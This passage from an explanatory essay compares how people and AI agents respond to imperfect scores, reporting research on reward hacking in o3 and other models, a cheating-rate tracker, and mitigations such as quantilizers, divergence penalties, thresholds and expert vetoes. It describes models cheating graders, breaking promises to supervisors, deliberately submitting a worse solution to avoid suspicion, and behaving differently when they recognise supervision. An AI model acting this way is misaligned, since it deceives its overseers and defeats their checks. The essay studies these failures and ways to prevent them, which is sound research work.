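2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

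Suppose a style appears in 70 per cent of the first copy's programs, where it is the grader's favourite, and in 30 per cent of the second copy's, where it is the users' favourite. The gap in favour of the grader is then 40 points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero. Swapping the preferences matters because a model that learns only that graders like a style may assume that users like it too.

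The documents described what each party preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, and this stage of training gave no rewards. Information alone changed the model's behaviour, as it changes employees' behaviour when their employer announces a bonus.

### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one long reinforcement learning run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

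They also tested honesty, which is more important than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learnt that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learnt the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
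|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so believing that graders reward completion hardly changed its behaviour, while believing that they reward honesty changed it a great deal. An agent like this would behave well under a grader that measured everything that mattered, so any omission in the grader does more harm.

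These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. For coding style, the increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and partly uncertain on the other two.

The researchers checked the method by training three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader. The documents about graders might also have been more persuasive than the others. The growth of the gap during o3's training is therefore better evidence than its size at any one stage.

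Training a model to cheat had a clearer effect. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the same increase. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, but one failed replication on a different model can't show which.

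### Why varied training may favour the grader

Developers usually try to stop an agent from learning a narrow trick by training it on more kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

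Suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts. With 10 kinds of task, the agent makes 10,000 attempts at each, enough to learn a separate trick for every kind. With 1,000 kinds, it makes only 100 attempts at each, so a trick that works on one kind gets little reinforcement. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks and supplying it, can earn reward on all 100,000 attempts.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. When reward-seeking is rarer at the start, training has to be more varied before it dominates, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate.

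Reward-seeking and doing the task as the user intended are both general strategies, so a greater variety of tasks doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage on tasks where the grader is wrong, because the reward-seeker is rewarded there and the honest agent isn't. More variety may therefore do harm if it brings in more badly graded tasks, but little harm if the added tasks are graded well.

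A trait can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates an agent with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depends only on an action's quality, but a second trait tends to accompany high quality, so training can make that trait more common too. Reward-seeking in o3 might likewise have grown partly as a by-product of some useful habit, such as thinking harder about what a task requires.

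### Agents differ widely

People who face the same bonus don't all cut the same corners, and agents vary at least as much. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates across the test's 25 scenarios:

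| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. General statements about how "AI agents" respond to scores are therefore of limited use, like general statements about how employees respond to bonuses. The rates also depend on the scenarios, and an agent might cheat in ways that none of the 25 scenarios would reveal.

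Even the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, isn't negligible. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the tracker's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At that rate, an agent that met 100 similar and independent opportunities would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once.

The tracker doesn't show why the models differ, but flawed training tasks are one possible cause. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. Hacker Opus often cheated on graded tasks. On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers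 told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

Hacker Opus resembles a salesperson who misleads customers to meet a target but is honest with friends. The two differ when someone relabels the situation, since most people wouldn't betray a friend just because a stranger said points were available.

Developers can also train an agent to have something like motives other than the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes training in which a small share of conversations rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception and reward hacking. This is encouraging, but a reward-seeking model could also do well on those benchmarks if it recognised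 what they measured.

### Scores that are too low

A score can also understate what someone can do. In people, this is usually because the test doesn't matter to them. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) gave American and Shanghai high school students a short mathematics test. Just before it began, they gave some students money and told them they would lose part of it for each question they got wrong. The students had no time to learn anything, so any improvement had to come from effort.

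The American students did substantially better with the money, and the Shanghai students did not. The researchers estimated that the same increase in effort would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 international mathematics ranking. Some of the gap between the two groups on a test with no consequences was therefore due to effort. Low effort contaminates a score rather than leaving part of the skill out of it.

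An artificial agent doesn't always aim for the highest score it can get. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model had gained access to the correct answers without permission. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. The resulting score indicated little about the model's ability.

A model might also underperform, without saying so, on work it has a reason to avoid. Suppose it completes 60 per cent of a set of coding tasks described as ordinary work, but only 45 per cent of closely matched tasks described as serving a purpose it objects to. An evaluator who saw only the second result would underestimate the model's coding ability by a quarter.

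The American students apparently lacked a reason to try, while a model like this would have a reason to underperform. A small payment can get students to try, but there is no obvious equivalent for the model. Matched tasks are a good way to detect both problems, because a difference in ability can't explain why the same performer does worse when only the description or the stakes have changed.

Tests can also make an agent look worse behaved than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how people are testing or monitoring them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the reverse. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, though not for estimating how often they respect warnings in real use.

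### Differences of degree and of kind

Agents make enormously more attempts than people, but this is a difference of degree. Teachers and pupils also find the weak points of a test, given enough years and shared exam papers. People also know what the scorer wants, which separates them from an agent like Sophy, but much less from a language model, which can read about a grader and change its behaviour before earning any reward.

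People and artificial agents differ fundamentally in their motives. A factory worker already has habits and standards before being offered a bonus, and weighs the bonus against them. During reinforcement learning, the score changes the agent's policy itself, including any tendencies that might have counteracted the score's influence. Long careers change people's standards too, but an employer can't adjust those standards directly or restore a worker to how they were a month earlier.

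A bonus also works mainly while people expect it, so a worker who learns that the scheme has ended has no further reason to rush. An agent already gets no reward in ordinary use, yet it keeps doing what training reinforced. To undo the score's effect, the developer has to retrain the agent or go back to an earlier version.

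## How should a score be used when part of the skill cannot be measured?

An agent keeps the habits its reward taught it, so a developer who knows that the reward leaves out part of the skill has to allow for the gap before releasing the agent. Trainers and examiners of people have a similar problem. All of them can push less hard for a high score, stop pushing once the score is good enough, bring in human judgement, or tell people who read the score what it leaves out.

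### Choosing at random from the best

Economists advise weakening an incentive that draws effort away from unmeasured work. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor devised and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, do something similar for an agent. The developer starts with a source of ordinary behaviour, such as the actions people would probably take, and ranks those actions by score. The agent then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, q.

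Keeping only a fraction q of the actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as common as before. If q is 0.05, no action becomes more than 20 times as common, so the expected hidden harm is at most 20 times its usual level, whatever the score leaves out.

Suppose one ordinary patch in 10,000 contains a fault that the tests miss and that costs $1 million, so the expected cost is $100 per patch. Quantilizing with q = 0.05 raises this to at most $2,000, even if every faulty patch gets a top score. An agent that always took the best-scoring patch might choose a faulty one every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one.

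Picking the best of 20 ordinary answers has the same limit, since it can't make any answer more than 20 times as common. The limit is useful only if 20 times the ordinary harm is tolerable, and it weakens when an agent makes a series of choices. Even with q = 0.5, an agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately can make a particular sequence of decisions 1,024 times as common.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple control tasks and games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, but the real aim was to keep moving without falling. Carey collected human demonstrations and trained quantilizers to imitate only the best-scoring ones.

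In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real aim than agents trained to maximise the score. They also did clearly better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations in the hopping task, but somewhat worse than it in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

The guarantee requires a limit on how much good the omitted part can do. Without that limit, large hidden harms and benefits might cancel out in ordinary behaviour, and selecting by score could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey proves that if the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

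### Penalising departures from a trusted policy

Developers of language models more often rely on the penalty for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure this distance with the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the original to give an answer, averaged over the trained model's answers.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out what such a penalty can guarantee. They define reward hacking by comparing an agent's true reward with that of a reference policy, which they call the *base policy*. They assume only that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters.

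In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true aim is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, the two are correlated. An agent trained on speed alone learnt to block the slip roads, so that cars already on the motorway moved freely and the others never got on. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in normal traffic did not reveal the problem.

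The usual penalty compares the agent's choices with the base policy's choices in each situation, but small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore changed the penalty to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and act in a particular way there.

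It also uses a different measure of distance, the *χ² divergence*, which rises faster than the KL divergence for rare behaviour. The penalty uses its square root. Suppose an agent always does something that the base policy does 1 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is 4.6 and the square root of the χ² divergence is 9.9. If the base policy does it only once in 10,000 times, the KL divergence doubles to 9.2, while the square root of the χ² divergence rises to 100.

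Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a similar guarantee:

true improvement ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and g is the gain on the proxy. Gains in both proxy and true reward are in standard deviations. If r = 0.6, g = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.2. Increasing g to 1.5 might raise χ² to 4.25, and the formula would then guarantee only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.23. The formula doesn't apply if the agent does things the base policy never does.

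In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that followed unrestricted training. The figures are true rewards, so higher is better. Those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
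| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, new penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tried | 8.54 |

These results are somewhat better than a developer should expect, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer could not do. For the chatbot, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

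Liu and colleagues trained agents for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, r. Their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with Laidlaw's method, and were usually competitive on the actual true reward. They also found that Laidlaw's method sometimes let agents reach situations the base policy never did, because the program that estimates the distance hadn't been trained enough. But their own method needs a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose one. The values they chose ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

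### What a limit costs

Limiting how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour restricts improvements as well as tricks. With the new penalty, agents still achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward in glucose control, but only 11 per cent in pandemic policy.

Quantilizers have the same drawback. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, choosing from the top 5 per cent gives an average score 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from the top 1 per cent increases this only to 2.67, but raises the limit on hidden harm from 20 to 100 times the usual level. A quantilizer also can never discover a method that nobody in its source of ordinary behaviour would use.

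In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems and measured both sides of the trade-off.

| Training | Mathematics (scored) | Truthfulness (not scored) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Without a KL penalty | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| With a KL penalty | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The penalty halved the gain in mathematics but prevented nearly all the damage to truthfulness. Li and colleagues then capped the penalty for answers the model had become confident about, and report that this kept most of both benefits.

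Some developers accept the risk and train without the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training method, drops it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it began. The method's reward checks only the final answer, so it wouldn't reveal a loss of truthfulness like the one Li and colleagues found. In *APO* (2025), a model without the penalty learnt faster at first, but its score on the reasoning test later fell, and it did worse on general benchmarks.

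A penalty doesn't always work. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four strengths of KL penalty on a model trained with a weak grader, and the model showed similar reward hacking at all four when a stronger grader evaluated it. A χ² penalty isn't always better than a KL penalty either. In *SpatialThinker* (2025), a χ² penalty did worse than no penalty on several tests of spatial reasoning, while a modest KL penalty did best overall. Developers therefore have to test a penalty on the task in question, using a held-out measure.

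### Good enough instead of as high as possible

A trainer can also stop rewarding a score once it is high enough. In the speed and care example, moving the first unit of effort to speed does little harm, but moving more causes serious losses. Trainees have no reason to exceed a pass mark of 6 for speed, whereas a prize for the fastest trainee would encourage them to keep moving effort to speed.

Surgical trainers often base their pass marks on how experienced practitioners perform, as in the Yale simulator trial. In *Metric-Based Simulation Training to Proficiency for Endovascular Thrombectomy in Ischemic Stroke*, Holtmannspötter, Crossley and colleagues (2022) explain how they did this for an operation that removes blood clots from the brain. They watched videos and listed the steps and errors, then asked independent specialists to approve the list. After checking that the list separated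 experts from novices, they set a benchmark that trainees must reach before treating patients.

They cite a randomised trial in shoulder surgery in which this kind of training reduced errors by 56 per cent compared with the standard approach. In their own two-day courses on clot removal, trainees improved but none reached the benchmark. With a fixed standard, some people need much more time, and a hospital has to be willing to give it to them.

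In *Randomised trial on the economic impact of proficiency‐based progression*, Puliatti, Rodriguez Peñaranda and colleagues (2026) calculated what that costs, using a trial in which 47 medical students learnt to stitch with a surgical robot. Everyone in the three groups that trained with the benchmark's list of steps and errors reached the benchmark, compared with 58 per cent of those taught in the traditional way by experienced surgeons. Students on the full programme needed about 3 hours of practice, and the traditional group needed 7.75.

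Developing the list and the course material cost €132,377. With 12 trainees, the full programme cost €14,139 each, twice as much as traditional teaching. The two cost the same at about 25 trainees, and with 500 the full programme cost less than half as much. But the comparison of results is slightly biased towards the programme. Its benchmark was also the measure of success, and the traditional group didn't train with the list, so some of the difference may come from the programme's trainees knowing what the assessors would count.

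In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the level beyond which raising an agent's reward stops helping. They trained GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, to continue conversations using two rewards. One measured how similar a reply was to a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the right purpose, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, the text's score on a separate evaluation first improved and then declined. Training the model to reach these turning points without exceeding them improved its evaluation results.

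The best pair of targets differed from the two turning points found separately, because the rewards were correlated. Finding the best pair also required running the separate evaluation repeatedly. Stopping at the peak, as in rubric training, would be simpler for a developer who can afford fresh human ratings throughout.

Agents can still learn to cheat when the score has a threshold, as coding agents do when they earn 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The threshold removes the reward for scoring above it but has no effect on how the agent reaches it. MIRI mentions an extreme version of this objection to thresholds, in which an agent that only has to do well enough builds another agent that maximises the score.

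A pass mark can change whom people help. A school judged by the share of pupils who pass can't improve its result by teaching those who are certain to pass or certain to fail. A high pass mark for one part of a skill can also draw effort away from the other parts. If the pass mark for speed were 9, a trainee with ten units of effort could reach it only by giving up nearly all care. And if the only pass mark is for the total, a strength in one part can offset a dangerous weakness in another, so examiners need separate minimums for the parts that matter most.

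### Combining many small judgements

Medical schools have developed a way to use judgement without relying on one examiner's opinion. *Introducing an assessment tool based on a full set of end-of-training EPAs* traces it to Olle ten Cate, who in 2005 proposed assessing *entrustable professional activities* (EPAs), which are whole pieces of work such as admitting a patient. The supervisor decides how much supervision the trainee needs to do the work safely, rather than giving marks for separate qualities.

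Supervisors answering this question can consider things that aren't on any checklist, such as whether the trainee admits to being unsure. They are also used to making such decisions. *Integration of Entrustable Professional Activities with the Milestones for Emergency Medicine Residents* points out that they do so dozens of times per shift, for instance when they choose whether to repeat a trainee's examination of a patient.

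In *programmatic assessment*, a single judgement serves mainly as feedback. A committee uses a large collection of judgements and other evidence to make the important decisions, such as whether a trainee may progress. *Pre-clerkship EPA assessments* reports research supporting both uses.

The collection has to be large because single ratings are unreliable. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework*, a study of 30 respiratory nurses, lasting differences between nurses accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in ratings. If all the remaining variation were independent random error, an average of 10 ratings would have a reliability of 0.69, and reaching 0.80 would take 18 ratings. These figures are rough because some of that variation probably came from nurses improving during the study.

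Rating students is a lot of work for supervisors. *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship* describes a programme in Minnesota in which 825 doctors made 10,034 ratings of 398 students, or about three per student per week. One assessor made 438 of the ratings. *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa* reports that the planners of a four-year course chose broad activities, such as managing a clinic, to keep the number of activities to 30 or 40.

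Pooling judgements can't make up for work that nobody watched. Supervisors gave 10,034 ratings, including 1,866 for oral presentations but only 109 for contributions to safety and improvement, so at least 289 of the 398 students had no rating for safety and improvement.

Developers could extend trust to agents in a similar way, letting an agent do low-risk tasks alone and widening its permissions as reviewers check more of its work. This is easier with agents in one respect, because many copies can attempt the same task on the same day. But a new version may behave differently, so its record has to start again. An agent may also behave better when it recognises that it is being supervised.

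### Letting an expert overrule the score

Averaging an expert's opinion with a score lets a high enough score outweigh any concern, but giving the expert a veto prevents this. Race stewards already have that kind of power over fast drivers, and OpenAI has promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch despite good test results.

Experts are biased, costly and inconsistent, which is a serious objection to relying on their judgment. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* cites evidence that supervisors' ratings can be inconsistent even when the supervisors broadly agree about a trainee. In *Education Research* (2026), a study of nurses and other non-physician practitioners in neurological intensive care, supervisors placed more trust in more experienced practitioners. Those practitioners may have been more skilled, but the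 supervisors knew whom they were rating, so they may also have been judging reputations.

An inconsistent expert can still be useful. Suppose 10 of 100 versions of an agent have a serious fault that the score misses. An expert blocks 6 of these but also wrongly blocks 9 of the 90 sound versions. Of the 85 versions that remain, 4 are faulty, so the share of faulty versions falls from 10 per cent to under 5 per cent. Whether that justifies losing 9 sound versions depends on how bad the fault is.

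The benefit disappears if the developer keeps resubmitting the same version. If the expert's decisions were independent each time, a faulty version with a 40 per cent chance of passing one review would have a 78 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The expert should therefore have to state the fault when rejecting a version, and the developer should have to fix it before resubmitting.

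Bias matters more when the veto applies to people. A developer whose good agent is blocked loses time, but a trainee may lose a career because an examiner dislikes their accent. Trainees need written reasons and an appeal to someone who hasn't seen the first decision. None of these studies tested a veto, so the case for it rests mostly on evidence that experts notice what scores leave out.

### Stating the omission

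An evaluator who can't fix a score can at least describe it accurately. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a study should state what its independent evaluation measures and not treat it as the truth. In one example, an automatic judge approved 23.1 per cent of an AI system's explanations before the prompt was revised and 80.0 per cent afterwards. But the new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

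Holtmannspötter and colleagues set a good example by writing that a trainee who matches experienced surgeons' technical performance has not necessarily acquired their wisdom. The aim is to make the technique automatic enough for the trainee to listen to the senior surgeon during an operation. A hospital can then see that the benchmark leaves out wisdom and that the senior surgeon has to supply it.

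The developer of a coding agent could write: "The agent's patches passed all tests on 74 per cent of 500 bug reports. We did not measure readability or whether maintainers would accept the patches, so a programmer should review each one before merging it." This statement takes almost no effort to write, but it has no effect on an agent already in training, and people who quote the 74 per cent may leave out the rest.

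### Which options suit people and which suit agents

| Option | People | Agents | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizing | Impractical, since people choose their own actions | Suitable where ordinary behaviour is safe and good enough to build on | Agents, on simple tasks |
| Penalty for departures | A weaker bonus is the nearest equivalent | Suitable, but the strength needs testing | Agents |
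| Threshold | Suitable, especially if supervision continues afterwards | Suitable if a held-out measure shows where to stop | Both |
| Many small judgements | Suitable where supervisors already watch the work | Possible, but each new version needs a new record | Mainly people |
| Expert veto | Needs reasons and an appeal | Needs a rule against repeated submission | Indirect evidence only |
| Stating the omission | Suitable | Suitable | Little direct evidence |

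Thresholds are the most promising option for both people and artificial agents, but researchers have tested different uses of them. In surgery, the benchmark is a minimum, and the trials tested whether requiring trainees to reach it made them better. For the language model, the target was also a maximum, and the experiment tested whether stopping there prevented harm. Practising beyond the benchmark probably does a surgeon no harm, but optimizing an agent further for the same reward can undo its gains.
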